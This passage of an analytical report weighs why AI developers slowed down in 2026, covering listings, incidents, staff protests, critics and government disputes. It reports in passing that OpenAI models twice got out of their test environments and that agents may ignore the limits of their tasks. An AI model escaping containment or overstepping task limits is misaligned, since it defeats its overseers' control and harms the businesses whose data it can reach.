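Both listed and private developers have also released safety reports on their models late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report, called a model card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, then private, took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers, listed or private, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

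### Other explanations

The incidents are the simplest explanation for most of the caution. OpenAI paused training twice, each time after a model got out of its test environment, and Anthropic's August pause followed breaches it had found in its own records. The November delay fits this explanation less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

Employees also had influence. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and Amodei answered with his first essay on slowing down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on listing day. Former employees told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Such growth could weaken a private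 company's culture too, so the listing may not be the cause.

Outside critics added to the pressure on Anthropic. Monitor.hr's *Čeka se da Claude sam sebi postane šef* reports that about 90 people, including the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, signed a statement, "MisAnthropic", accusing the company of calling for an industry slowdown while quietly removing its own safety limits. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced a costly delay. Amodei may have been responding to those critics, keeping the promise he made at the Nasdaq, or doing what he had planned all along.

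Governments gave developers further reasons to be careful. In June, two weeks after submitting its draft prospectus, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government, which had flagged some of its models as dangerous because of flaws that Anthropic considered minor. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives publicly defended the ability in question as normal for any model that can write secure code. A developer that has been through such a dispute will want to look careful before another one.

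Concern about customers probably mattered too, though there is less direct evidence for this. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is defective for any business that gives it access to payroll or patient records. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason alone.

Five developers are too few to separate the effect of a stock market listing from these other causes. The publicly known training pauses among them came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two without listed shares for nearly the whole year. This is poor evidence that listing makes developers less cautious. If exactly two of the five were going to pause for reasons unrelated to the stock market, and every pair was equally likely, the chance of it being the two unlisted ones is 1 in 10. Meta, a listed company, also delayed a model. Mark Zuckerberg cited that delay in September while suggesting that the industry as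 a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The five companies also influence one another. OpenAI's disclosure in July made Anthropic's more likely. A pause at one company changes what another loses by waiting. Comparing Anthropic before and after 19 November doesn't solve the problem either, because the duties of a public company began to affect it months earlier, when its lawyers started drafting the prospectus.

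At the end of November, Anthropic did not yet face some of the pressures of being a listed company. The restriction on analysts publishing about it was due to end around 14 December, so its managers had few published forecasts to miss when they announced the delay. In January they will have to decide whether the new model is safe enough to train, and by then investors will be watching the company's quarterly results.
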